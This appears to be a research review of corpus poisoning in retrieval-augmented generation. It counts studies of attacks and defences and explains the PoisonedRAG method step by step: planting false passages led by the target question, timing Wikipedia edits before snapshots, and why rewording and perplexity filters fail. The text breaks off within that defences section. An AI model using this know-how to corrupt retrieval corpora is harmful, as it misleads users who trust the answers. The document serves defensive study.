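# Corpus integrity in retrieval-augmented generation: what has been studied and what has not

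## How RAG uses a corpus, and what integrity and provenance mean

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question with the help of passages fetched from an external collection of documents. This collection, called the corpus, may be a company's private files, a copy of Wikipedia or the live web. Chatbots that search the web before answering use RAG, as do office assistants that draw on internal documents. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced and named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020).

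A language model without retrieval has only the knowledge that training stored in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that this knowledge is hard to correct or extend, that it offers little insight into why the model gave an answer, and that models sometimes produce fluent falsehoods, known as hallucinations. To address these problems, they kept part of the knowledge outside the network, as ordinary text that people can read and replace.

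### From document to answer

Lewis and colleagues asked their system questions including "Who is the President of Peru?" Suppose a user asks this question in December 2018, when the correct answer is Martín Vizcarra, who took office that March.

Someone has to decide what goes into the corpus before the system can answer questions. Lewis and colleagues chose a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and used software to cut its articles into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Short passages fit into a model's input more easily than whole articles and match specific questions more closely. An encoder, which is a small neural network, then turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. These embeddings were stored in an index. Ingestion is the whole process of admitting documents to the corpus,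 cutting them into passages and indexing them.

When the user asks about Peru, an encoder turns the question into a list of the same length. The retriever then scores passages against it, often by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses three. If the question becomes (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), a passage on the Peruvian presidency at (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) scores 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.94. A passage on Peruvian potatoes at (0.7, 0.6, 0.0) scores 0.69, and one on the President of France at (0.2, 0.1, 0.9) scores 0.55. The retriever keeps the k highest-scoring passages, and the operator sets k. With k = 2, it drops the passage on France. Lewis and colleagues trained their system with k at 5 and at 10.

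Most current systems paste the top k passages into the model's prompt, the text it receives as input, together with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages. The 2020 design was a little different. In one version the model worked from each passage separately, and the system added up the results, weighted by how well each passage had matched:

P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

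The sum includes only the top k passages. In either design, a passage outside the top k has no effect on the answer. If the system works as intended, the top k includes the passage on the presidency, the model writes "Martín Vizcarra", and the user gets a link to the Wikipedia article.

Pipelines have since grown longer. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One language model rewrote each question as up to seven searches. Each search fetched 200 documents using BM25, a formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The system merged the rankings, other models graded the results for relevance, and yet another model reordered the top 30. The team also removed near-duplicates, since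 by one estimate 39.6% of the documents in that corpus have a copy. These steps help find relevant text without repetition, but none of the scores depends on who wrote a document or who let it into the corpus.

### What the benchmarks score

Lewis and colleagues, who introduced RAG, tested whether it improved factual accuracy and kept answers current. Evaluators compared 452 pairs of machine-written quiz clues and judged the RAG version more factual in 42.7% of cases and the version without retrieval more factual in 7.1%. The team also built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy, then asked who held 82 leadership posts, such as the presidency of Peru, that had changed hands between those dates. Swapping the index changed the system's answers without retraining. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68% of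 the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index, but only 4% of the 2018 leaders with the 2016 index.

Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage, and described the external memory as human-readable and "human-writable". They conceded that Wikipedia, or any other source, will probably never be entirely factual. Their list of possible harms includes fake news and spam that people might generate with the system, but not an outsider editing the index to change the answers.

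Later benchmarks also focused on quality. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, report on more than 150 submissions from teams that all used the same supplied corpus and 105 queries. Assessors graded retrieved passages for relevance from 0 to 4, checked how many "nuggets" (short units of essential information) each answer covered, and scored citations. A sentence receives 1 point if the cited passage fully supports it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. If an answer has three sentences, one fully supported by its citation, one partially supported and one with no citation, its citation precision is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 and its recall is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5.

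That last test compares each sentence in the answer with the passage it cites. If a passage in the corpus names the wrong president of Peru, a sentence that repeats the name and cites the passage earns full marks. The nuggets also depend on the corpus, because they come from documents in it that assessors or models have judged relevant. A false statement in such a document could become a nugget unless a human editor caught it.

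Faithfulness, another common measure, has the same limit. The widely used RAGAS toolkit defines it as the number of claims in an answer that the retrieved text supports, divided by the total number of claims (*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, 2026). Another evaluation tool instead looks for claims that contradict the retrieved text. With that tool, *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports faithfulness of 0.893 to 0.902 for systems with retrieval and 0.978 for a model that had no retrieved text to contradict.

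Some competitions do compare answers with a reference answer. *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) describes one that combined correctness, judged against a reference, with faithfulness to the retrieved passages. A reference answer can expose a falsehood only if the falsehood is in the test corpus. The organisers of these contests give every team a fixed collection, such as TREC's 2026 collection of about 553 million documents. Teams take the collection as given, and no attacker can add to it.

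*RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark that deliberately damages the corpus, shows how much depends on that assumption. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 42.3% with no retrieval and 98.6% with a clean corpus. With factual errors in the documents it scored 27%, well below its score without retrieval. The benchmark was motivated by ordinary errors, such as outdated files, conflicting versions and misread scans. A buyer who sees only the 98.6% score cannot tell whether their own corpus is clean or who could alter it.

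Researchers have begun to measure this dependence directly. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) proposes, among other measures, the rate at which retrieved text makes a model abandon a correct answer it would otherwise have given. This rate measures the damage once bad text has reached the model. How the text got into the corpus is a separate question, one of security. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They leave out RAGBench, an established benchmark, which they say tests ordinary quality.

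### Integrity, provenance, truth and relevance

Corpus integrity means that the corpus contains only what authorised processes put there, unaltered since. A single document has integrity here if an authorised process added it and it hasn't been changed since. Provenance is a checkable record of where a document came from, who issued it and what was done to it. Truth means that the document's statements are correct, and relevance means that they bear on the question. A good result on one of these properties is usually not evidence for the others, though people often treat it as such. Each document below could be in a company's corpus when an employee asks who is President of Peru, and each has exactly one of the four properties.

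| Document | Integrity | Provenance | Truth | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An anonymous leaflet with the wrong height for a mountain, which the archivist scanned years ago and nobody has touched since | Yes | No | No | No |
| A supplier's digitally signed brochure with an inflated sales figure, uploaded by someone with no right to add files | No | Yes | No | No |
| An unsigned but correct bus timetable, uploaded by the same person | No | No | Yes | No |
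| An unsigned note that names the wrong person as President of Peru, uploaded by the same person | No | No | No | Yes |

The retriever will pick the last one.

The 2016 Wikipedia index in the experiment by Lewis and colleagues had perfect integrity, but it was wrong about nearly every leader who had taken office since. False documents can also be traceable, as with the fraudulent publications that *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) notes in PubMed, the medical literature database. Such a paper can correctly list its authors, journal and publication date and still contain invented data. Conversely, a true document can lack provenance. If a technician leaves an unsigned note correcting a wrong valve pressure in the official manual, a rule that admits only signed documents would keep the manual and exclude the note.

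Integrity is the easiest of the four to check by machine. NIST (2025) describes a basic test for downloaded training data, in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, that would work equally well for a corpus. The publisher posts a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, and the recipient recomputes it from the downloaded copy. If the two hashes match, the recipient has the same file the publisher hashed, though its contents may still be mistaken or deliberately false.

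The definition also depends on what "authorised" means. In a company's document store the meaning is clear, because somebody decides who may add files. Anyone may edit Wikipedia, so a malicious edit is an authorised change, and a copy that includes it is faithful. A web crawler set to collect whatever it finds has no unauthorised input. For open corpora like these, strict integrity guarantees very little, and an operator who wants protection has to check provenance or truth.

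The word "provenance" is one source of confusion. When Lewis and colleagues wrote in their 2020 paper about providing provenance for a model's decisions, they meant showing which passage lay behind an answer. In this report, provenance means where the document itself came from. A system can perfectly identify the passage behind each answer while its operator knows nothing about the origin of the documents.

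### Poisoned corpora, poisoned training data and injected prompts

Corpus poisoning means adding or altering documents in a corpus so that a RAG system gives answers an attacker wants.

In training-data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the examples from which a model learns. *Poison Training Data*, an entry in the catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, describes vulnerabilities that such data embed in the model and that a trigger in a later input activates. The damage is in the model's parameters, so deleting the bad file afterwards does not undo it. Poisoning a corpus leaves the parameters unchanged. Removing the false passage from the index stops the system from retrieving it, for the same reason that Lewis and colleagues could update their system by swapping one index for another.

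Prompt injection works through instructions. The indirect kind hides them in material that the model will process, such as a web page or an email, and works because a language model receives data and commands through the same channel. A poisoned passage need not contain any instruction. It can simply name the wrong person as President of Peru, and the model uses the statement as it would use any other evidence. A filter built to recognise commands will not detect a false statement of this kind.

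The reference works disagree on where to draw the line between corpus poisoning and prompt injection. NIST classifies attacks by what the attacker must control. It puts "knowledge base poisoning" under indirect prompt injection because both require control of an outside resource that the model takes in while running. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* entry covers both false information and hidden instructions. *DenialRAG* (2026), a study of single-document attacks, treats corpus poisoning and prompt injection as separate threats. This narrower usage is more helpful for judging defences, but the categories overlap, since a planted document that carries a hidden command belongs to both.

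### Three routes into a corpus

The first way false text can enter a corpus is through public editing. Anyone can change most Wikipedia articles, and a false edit reaches a RAG system if the operator copies the page before another editor reverts it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that conservatively estimated that 6.5% of Wikipedia documents are open to malicious edits.

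Web crawling opens a second route. An attacker can publish a new page, without access to anyone else's, as long as the crawler or search engine picks it up. Search engine optimization can help with that. An attacker can also buy a domain. NIST describes this attack for training sets distributed as lists of web addresses, where the attacker buys some of the listed domains and replaces their content. A RAG system that keeps retrieving pages from an address because it was once reliable has the same weakness.

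In a private corpus, an employee with permission to write to a shared folder can add a false document, and so can an intruder who has that employee's password. MITRE's *Retrieval Content Crafting* lists both a break-in and abuse of the ordinary ingestion process as ways to get material into a RAG database. Company wikis and imports from outside suppliers let more people contribute. A stolen account also makes the provenance record misleading, because the log correctly names the account that uploaded the file, but anyone who reads it will blame the employee instead of the intruder.

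None of the three routes requires access to the model. Zou and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2024, wrote that existing studies had concentrated on RAG's accuracy or efficiency, "leaving its security largely unexplored". The 2020 paper and the TREC evaluations broadly fit that description of the studies' focus. The claim about security is harder to judge because "security" covers attacks, the filters meant to stop them, and controls on what enters a corpus. Researchers may have studied one of these thoroughly and another hardly at all, so whether the claim still holds in December 2026 may depend on which one is meant.

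## A count of the research on RAG security

The most detailed count of research on RAG security is in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Xu and colleagues, which covers 135 works: 64 on attacks, 56 on defences and 15 on evaluation. The totals for attacks and defences are close, but most of the attacks begin in the corpus (42 of 64), and few of the defences protect or repair it (4 of 56).

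### From 17,256 records to 135 works

Xu and colleagues searched five online collections of research papers for work that first appeared between 1 May 2020 and 30 April 2026. A paper had to have both a RAG term and a security term in its title or abstract. The long list of security terms included "attack", "poison" and "provenance", but also "robust" and "reliable", which are common in papers about ordinary answer quality. The search returned 17,256 records.

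The team screened these with a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first on titles and abstracts and then on full texts. A paper passed if one of its main subjects was the security, privacy or integrity of the outside knowledge and it offered something concrete, such as an attack, a defence or a measurement. That left 552 eligible works. Experts picked 132 of them as representative, meaning each added something distinct, such as a new mechanism or kind of threat. They found three more by following citations, including Greshake and colleagues' 2023 study of indirect prompt injection.

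The 552 works are 3.2% of the 17,256 records. Because the search returned only records that contained a security term, this percentage is not the share of RAG research that deals with security. Working out that share would also require a count of the RAG papers without a security term.

Xu and colleagues then labelled each work by the stage of the system it concerns. An attacker can act on the corpus before any search, on retrieval, on the prompt once it contains retrieved text, or on the answers, which can leak private documents. PoisonedRAG, which plants documents, is an attack on the corpus. An attack that adds a few characters to the user's question to make the retriever fetch the wrong passages belongs under retrieval because it leaves the corpus unchanged.

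The same scheme applies to defences, so the figure of 4 understates how many address corpus poisoning. A filter that discards suspicious passages after the search counts as a retrieval defence, even if its purpose is to catch poisoned documents. Many of the other 52 defences try to keep a false document from reaching the model or changing its answer, but they leave the document in the corpus, where it can turn up again for the next user.

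### The four defences that act on the corpus

Two of the four are provenance controls. D-RAG (Andersen et al., 2025) uses a blockchain to verify knowledge entering a decentralised RAG system. Its title describes it as a privacy-preserving framework, so integrity may not be its main aim. Proof-Carrying Answers (Shukla and Joshi, 2025) attaches a cryptographic record to the path from the evidence to the answer.

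The other two are RAGForensics (2025) and *Who Taught the Lie?* (2026). Both start from a bad answer the system has given and trace it to the passages responsible. An operator can then delete those passages, but at least one user has already received the answer. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes such tracing as "largely diagnostic rather than preventive". Baolei Zhang is the first author of both tracing papers, so the four defences come from only three teams.

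That leaves two works whose methods could stop a false document before it does any damage. Xu and colleagues regard this as a mismatch. Their view is reasonable because a filter at the retrieval stage has to catch a planted document every time a matching question comes in, whereas a check at ingestion has to catch it only once.

### Attacks on many questions at once

The survey's second imbalance concerns the attacker's target. In a fixed-target attack, the attacker picks a question in advance, such as "Who is the President of Peru?", and plants text to match it. In an aggregate attack, the attacker wants to shift the answers to many future questions without knowing their wording. Xu and colleagues give the example of making an entity look financially healthy. If the entity is a company, users might ask about its debts, its share price or whether to take a job there, and the attacker gains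 if the answers are favorable overall.

Of the 64 attacks, 31 are aggregate. Only 2 of the 56 defences and 1 of the 15 evaluation studies deal with aggregate attacks, and all three are mainly about confidentiality (keeping private documents from leaking). The survey therefore includes no defence or evaluation study that is mainly about false information spread across many questions. Some of the 31 attacks may also be about stealing documents, so comparing 31 with zero could overstate the gap.

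Aggregate attacks are hard to defend against because there is often no correct answer to check against. Unlike a wrong name for a president, a slightly too favourable account of a company's finances may be defensible in every single answer and still mislead people overall. Attackers face difficulties too. Tran and colleagues discuss UniC-RAG, which uses a small set of planted texts against many questions at once. How well it works depends on how closely the attacker's sample of questions resembles what users really ask.

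The figure of 31 needs some caution because an earlier version of the survey by Xu and colleagues, which had no fixed search protocol, described such attacks as "still few". The change may come from the new search, how the coders defined the category, or new papers. Both versions included almost nothing on defences.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The experts' selection is the biggest source of doubt. They passed over 420 eligible works, and because they were looking for distinct contributions, ten similar attacks may appear in the count as one. The 135 works they chose are closer to a catalogue of ideas than to a sample of papers, so the ratio of 42 corpus attacks to 4 corpus defences is not a reliable guide to the literature as a whole. Still, the 420 would have to contain 38 more corpus defences than corpus attacks just to make the totals equal across all the eligible works.

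Xu and colleagues also filed each work under one primary stage, which lowers their count of corpus defences. Tran and colleagues discuss five works under corpus sanitization, including SeCon-RAG, which filters the database itself, and RAGRank, which takes a source's authority into account when ranking passages. Of these works, Xu and colleagues cite only SeCon-RAG, and an earlier version of their paper filed it under retrieval. That version also counted RAGShield, which checks numerical claims in documents against other sources, as a corpus defence. The latest version still cites RAGShield, but not as one of the four corpus defences.

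The search used RAG terms, so it may have missed relevant work from neighbouring fields such as database research, where people can study the integrity of a collection without mentioning RAG. *V3DB* (2026), for example, describes a database that can prove that its search results match a fixed, publicly committed snapshot of the collection. It appeared in March 2026, inside the search window, but its title contains no RAG term and it isn't in the survey's reference list.

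A generous count that adds RAGShield, V3DB and all five works from Tran and colleagues raises the number of corpus defences from 4 to 11, about a quarter of the 42 corpus attacks. An equally generous search for attacks would raise the number of attacks too.

Using a language model for screening probably matters less. The model had instructions to flag unclear cases for human review, although a confident mistake would have been harder to catch. Such mistakes could explain the gap only if they fell very heavily on corpus defences. The count is reliable enough to show the direction of the imbalance, but not its exact ratio.

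### Other counts, and several claims to be new

Other surveys report quite different overall shares of attack and defence papers. Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, analysed 43 publications and classed 31 (72%) as attack papers and 9 (21%) as defence papers. In the larger survey by Xu and colleagues, the shares are 47% and 41%. The search terms probably account for some of the difference. Nouyep and colleagues ran six searches of paper titles on a preprint server, none of which included the word "defence", and "RAG attack" alone produced 31 of the 67 results. They also cite a review by Bodea and colleagues of 72 publications on RAG privacy, in which 56% were attack papers and 36% were defence papers.

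The counts agree more closely on the corpus. Nouyep and colleagues catalogued 38 distinct attacks, 16 of which enter at document ingestion. Of those 16, 14 are poisoning attacks. They also list 20 risks to the corpus. All but two have at least one countermeasure, and corpus poisoning has 11, which seems at first to contradict the picture of an unprotected corpus.

The catalogue lists 72 countermeasures, but the literature it draws on includes only nine defence papers. A countermeasure can be included on thin evidence, such as a suggestion at the end of an attack paper or a logical deduction. Nouyep and colleagues acknowledge that many did not come from systematically evaluated work.

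*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts data poisoning at 28.4% of the literature, the largest single category, and general defence frameworks at 14.9%. The review covered 152 papers, but the percentages must be based on a different total, because no whole number of papers out of 152 gives 14.9%. The figures are therefore little more than a rough guide to how the research is distributed.

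Mu and colleagues call their March 2026 review the first end-to-end survey of RAG security. Its table lists five earlier surveys, all from 2025, which they consider incomplete. In June, Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues wrote in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) that a unified treatment across different types of deployment "remains limited" and presented their survey as filling the gap. In August, Tran and colleagues presented another unified overview, with a table of previous surveys that includes neither of these reviews. Xu and colleagues don't cite the review by Mu and colleagues either.

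The field is growing so fast that people who survey it miss each other's surveys. A claim in a paper's introduction that nobody has studied a topic is therefore weak evidence, even when made in good faith. Omissions from the surveys' own classification schemes are more informative. Tran and colleagues sort defences into retrieval, reranking, generation and tracing stages, with no stage for ingestion.

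### Work since April 2026

Researchers have continued to publish new attacks since Xu and colleagues finished their search. *DenialRAG* appeared in August, followed in September by *ToxicRAG* (2026), which also plants a single document per question, and *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026), which distributes the attack.

Researchers have begun to pay more attention to protecting the corpus in its own right. At least four works between May and November proposed or tested controls on what is in the collection, as many as Xu and colleagues found for the previous six years. The four works make fairly cautious claims about how well such controls work. Nobody has searched these months systematically, so there is no new ratio to compare with 42 to 4.

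The earliest, *VectorSmuggle* (2026), proposes a cryptographic record of provenance for stored embeddings. According to its survey of commercial products, the major vector databases don't appear to offer built-in ways to verify where an embedding came from or to keep a tamper-evident record of later changes. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) deals with collections that take in new documents continuously. It points out that earlier studies of filtering and tracing mostly used a corpus that stayed fixed during the test, unlike a company's document store or a news index.

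*Signed but Steerable* (2026) concerns documents whose text is intact but whose stored embedding, which the retriever uses for ranking, no longer matches the text. A digital signature shows who wrote an entry, but it doesn't help if the attacker controls the program that writes and signs entries. The remedy is to recompute the embedding from the text and compare it with the stored one. The usual comparison fails on the compressed formats that many systems use, so the paper proposes one that works on the compressed codes.

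*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports the clearest test of a simple integrity check. The system answers questions about building rules, and one layer of its defence excludes any document whose hash isn't on a list of approved hashes. This layer was the most effective, letting through no passages from unapproved documents, and it did so without judging their content.

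Some attacks still succeeded because LightRAG also builds a graph of the things its documents mention, with a short description of each, and the poison reached the model through these descriptions. The hash list also can't distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine new amendment to the rules, and better engineering won't change that. This matters because users of such a system need the latest amendments most.

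There may also be a limit to what inspecting incoming documents can prevent. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), a follow-up to an earlier defence of this kind, shows how to defeat that defence with a coordinated set of documents. The argument extends to every check that looks only at the documents themselves. Provenance checks avoid this limit because they depend on who sent a document, but they require a way to establish identity, which open sources such as the web usually lack. If the argument is right, the two provenance papers among the original four address the more promising kind of control, but only for corpora whose contributors the operator can identify.

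### What "unexplored" has come to mean

Zou and colleagues were nearly right when they wrote in 2024 that researchers had left RAG's security "largely unexplored". Nouyep and colleagues searched titles back to January 2020 and found no security work from before 2024. Some relevant research existed, including the 2023 study by Greshake and colleagues and early work on poisoning the kind of retriever that RAG uses, but there was little under the name of RAG.

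By 2025 it was already hard to defend the claim that RAG security as a whole was little studied. Of the five surveys from that year in the table by Mu and colleagues, four covered attacks on RAG. Authors in 2026 still make similar claims, but about much smaller areas. Palanisamy and colleagues call the step that assembles retrieved passages into a prompt "underexplored". Tran and colleagues say the same of privacy in RAG systems that use graphs or images. Nouyep and colleagues describe a structured model that links attacks to weaknesses and risks as less explored.

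The sentence from 2024 is therefore out of date about attacks on the corpus. Violations of corpus integrity are among the most studied problems in RAG security. The sentence is still largely right about how to protect a corpus, despite the recent work, and it also holds for measurement. The largest group of benchmarks that Xu and colleagues describe tests whether an attacker can steer the system to a chosen answer. Such a benchmark can show an operator how often the answers go wrong, but not how many false documents got past ingestion or how long they stayed in the corpus.

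## PoisonedRAG: five inserted passages per question

Much of the research on steering a RAG system to a chosen answer builds on the PoisonedRAG experiment. Zou and colleagues posted it as a preprint in February 2024 and presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. They added five short passages per question to a collection of 2,681,468 texts, and the system then answered 97% of the questions with the false answers they had chosen. Later researchers have reused these questions and compared new attacks with PoisonedRAG.

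### The attacker's objective

The attacker picks M questions, Q₁ to Q_M, and a false answer to each, R₁ to R_M. In the paper's own example the question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the attacker wants the answer "Tim Cook" instead of Sam Altman. The attacker then looks for a set of passages, G, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

(1/M) × Σ I[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ, D ∪ G)) = Rᵢ ]

D is the clean corpus, and D ∪ G is the corpus with the attacker's passages added. E(Qᵢ, D ∪ G) is the set of k passages the retriever selects for question Qᵢ, and LLM(…) is the answer the model writes from them. I[…] equals 1 if that answer is the one the attacker chose and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the successes, and dividing it by M gives the attack success rate. If 97 of 100 questions get the attacker's chosen answer, the rate is 0.97.

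Solving this directly for G is very hard, so Zou and colleagues derived two conditions that a single passage should meet.

The retrieval condition is that an inserted passage must be in E, because a passage outside the top k has no effect on the answer. With k = 5, at most four other passages can score higher than the passage about Tim Cook for the question about OpenAI.

The passage must also lead the model to the chosen answer R, which is the generation condition. Zou and colleagues test this by giving the model the question Q with only the passage P and checking whether LLM(Q, P) = R. They reason that a passage that produces R alone is more likely to do so alongside other passages. This test is a shortcut, because the attack only requires the k passages together to produce R, and a passage that works alone can still fail when four others contradict it.

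A true article on OpenAI's leadership meets the retrieval condition but not the generation condition. A claim that Tim Cook runs OpenAI does the opposite if better matches push it out of the top k. The paper's comparison attacks on one dataset, Natural Questions, show what happens in such cases:

| Inserted text | Inserted passages that reached the top five | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless text tuned only to attract the retriever | 99% | 1% |
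| Text tuned only to make a model give the answer | 0% | 2% |
| A plausible false claim with nothing added for the retriever | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the retriever | 96% | 97% |

The plain false claim worked surprisingly well, and on another dataset, HotpotQA, it succeeded every time. PoisonedRAG adds text to make the passage more likely to be retrieved. This text can simply be the question itself, repeated at the start of the passage, so the attack takes little technical skill.

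### Design and results

Zou and colleagues used three standard question sets, each with its own corpus. Natural Questions has a corpus of about 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia. HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, also draws on Wikipedia and has about 5.2 million texts. MS MARCO has about 8.8 million, taken from web pages collected through Microsoft's Bing search engine.

The team drew 100 questions at random from each dataset, in ten rounds of ten with no repeats. All had short factual answers, which made success easy to score. GPT-4 proposed a wrong answer to each question, and the team checked by hand that it was wrong. Without an attack, the system correctly answered 70% of the questions from Natural Questions, 80% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS MARCO.

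PoisonedRAG considered two attackers. One could neither see the retriever's parameters nor send it queries. The other knew the parameters, which is realistic if the operator uses a publicly available retriever. Neither could read the corpus or query the language model.

Across eight language models and three datasets, the attack succeeded on 88% to 99% of questions without access to the retriever and on 74% to 99% with it. On Natural Questions, access raised the share of inserted passages that reached the top five from 96% to 100%, but the success rate with the default model, Google's PaLM 2, stayed at 97%. Zou and colleagues suspect that tuning a passage for the retriever sometimes damages its meaning. Whatever the reason, an operator gains little by keeping the choice of retriever secret.

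The eight models were PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna. All date from 2022 or 2023, so the percentages show how these older models behaved.

The automatic scoring slightly overstated the attack's success. A program counted a success whenever the attacker's chosen answer appeared anywhere in the output. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the program's success rate was 97%, while human readers found 92%. One output counted as a success mentioned the false name only to say it was true in an alternate universe, then gave the right one. The samples are also small. With 100 questions, a result of 97% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 92% to 99%, so gaps of a few points between settings mean little.

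The attack succeeded somewhat less often against more elaborate systems. On Natural Questions, its success rate was 77% against Self-RAG and 78% against CRAG, two RAG designs that assess the quality of retrieved text before using it. An agent that could search several times before answering gave the attacker's answer to 72% of questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS MARCO. Later retests on fuller corpora have also found lower success rates.

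### Why the share of the corpus hardly matters

Five passages added to 2,681,468 clean texts make up about 0.00019% of the corpus, or one text in 536,000. Each run targeted ten questions at once, so the corpus held 50 inserted passages, or about 0.0019% of its texts.

The model received only five passages per question, and on average 4.8 of them (96%) were the attacker's. A clean text can hinder the attack only if it matches the question closely enough to be among those five. A million extra articles about football would not help with a question about OpenAI. When Zou and colleagues tested the Natural Questions items on a copy of Wikipedia with 21,015,324 passages, nearly eight times as many texts as before, the attack's success rate went from 97% to 95%, a difference within the margin of error.

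Corpus size does have some effect, because a bigger collection usually holds more good matches. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tested an attack that inserts one passage per question. When the corpus grew 210-fold, from 100,000 to 21 million passages, the attack's success rate fell by about a third, from 59.8% to 41.5%.

The number of poisoned passages among the five matters much more. In the preprint's appendix, Zou and colleagues varied it directly on Natural Questions, for the attacker without access to the retriever:

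| Poisoned passages among the five read | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) criticizes PoisonedRAG for working only when poisoned texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. A single poisoned passage succeeded on 48% of the 100 questions, but the system got 30 of them wrong even without an attack. Clean passages don't always contain the correct answer, so the false passage may often have had no correct one to compete with. Even if the attack succeeded on all 30 of those questions, it must also have overturned at least 18 answers that were right before. The criticism is therefore too strong as a rule, though it correctly describes when the attack is most reliable.

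### What the attacker must know and control

PoisonedRAG depends on knowing the question in advance, but the exact wording is less important. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a later attack of their own, AuthChain, by rewording the questions after planting passages. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the success rate fell only from 81% to 79%. It fell more, from 74% to 57% with GPT-3.5, when three rounds of related conversation came before the question.

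The attack has almost no effect on questions it doesn't target. Zou and colleagues tested 1,000 other questions from Natural Questions. When the attacker had no access to the retriever, poisoned passages were retrieved for 0.3% of these questions and changed none of the answers. An attacker who guesses wrong about what users will ask therefore gains nothing. The attack is also hard to discover, because an operator who spot-checks the system with other questions will see normal answers.

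The attacker must also be able to write to the corpus. Zou and colleagues added the passages directly to the research datasets, so they did not test any of the routes described earlier. Even in the large Wikipedia test, they inserted the passages directly, so no editor had a chance to remove them.

Finally, the text has to stay in the corpus until someone asks the question, as it always did in the experiment. The 97% is therefore the chance of success once the passages are in place. A real attack would be less likely to succeed, depending on how often the passages fail to get in or disappear too soon. PoisonedRAG does not measure how often either happens.

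### The estimate that 6.5% of Wikipedia could be poisoned

Zou and colleagues cite the 6.5% estimate to show that write access is realistic. It comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), a study of the data used to train models. The estimate applies to snapshots, the complete copies of Wikipedia that its operator publishes twice a month. Developers download these because Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site.

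An attacker can poison a snapshot even though editors often undo vandalism within minutes. The process that makes the snapshot copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given article and edit that article shortly before. If the process copies the article before an editor reverts the change, the false text stays in that snapshot permanently, even after the live page is correct again.

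Carlini and colleagues considered it unethical to edit Wikipedia, so they worked from 18 months of its edit records. They measured how long reversals took and combined this with the error in their predictions of when each article would be copied. From this they estimated, for each article, the probability that a well-timed edit would still be in place when the article was copied into the snapshot. The average was 6.5%, on deliberately cautious assumptions.

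The 6.5% figure is roughly the share of false edits that would reach the snapshot if someone made one to every article. It doesn't mean that a particular 6.5% of articles are open to attack and the rest are safe. An attacker who keeps trying on one article has better odds. Carlini and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would ever poison 6.5% of the whole encyclopedia, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive addresses. Many smaller editions are more exposed, with higher rates than English in 22 of the 35 other languages they studied and a maximum of 25.3%.

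The estimate applies fairly well to a RAG system built on a snapshot, such as the December 2018 copy of Wikipedia in the large PoisonedRAG test. A false edit in that copy would remain until the operator loaded a newer snapshot.

The snapshot attack carries over badly to a chatbot that reads live pages, because someone must ask the question while the false text is still up. According to Carlini and colleagues, editors make about half of all reversals within five minutes and 90% within a day. A live system might therefore show the false text only briefly, though the attacker would no longer have to predict a copying time and could try again. The reversal times also don't cover false statements that nobody notices, which would persist on the live page as well as in the snapshot.

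Carlini and colleagues also proposed a control at ingestion, in which Wikipedia would hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. They estimated that this would reduce vandalism in the snapshot by a factor of five. A RAG operator could use the same delay for any source that other people watch and correct, but the corpus would always be a day behind.

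### The defences that Zou and colleagues tried

Zou and colleagues tested four defences against their own attack and found all of them insufficient.

One defence is to reword the user's question before searching, so that passages written for the original wording may no longer match. Rewording lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Most attacks still succeeded because a reworded question keeps its meaning, and the retriever matches by meaning.

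Another defence looks for passages with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Garbled prose has high perplexity, but GPT-4 had written the false claims, and they read normally. A threshold strict enough to catch most of the poisoned passages also flagged a large share of the clean ones.

Removing duplicate texts had no effect at all. The team generated each of the five passages separately, so no two were identical.

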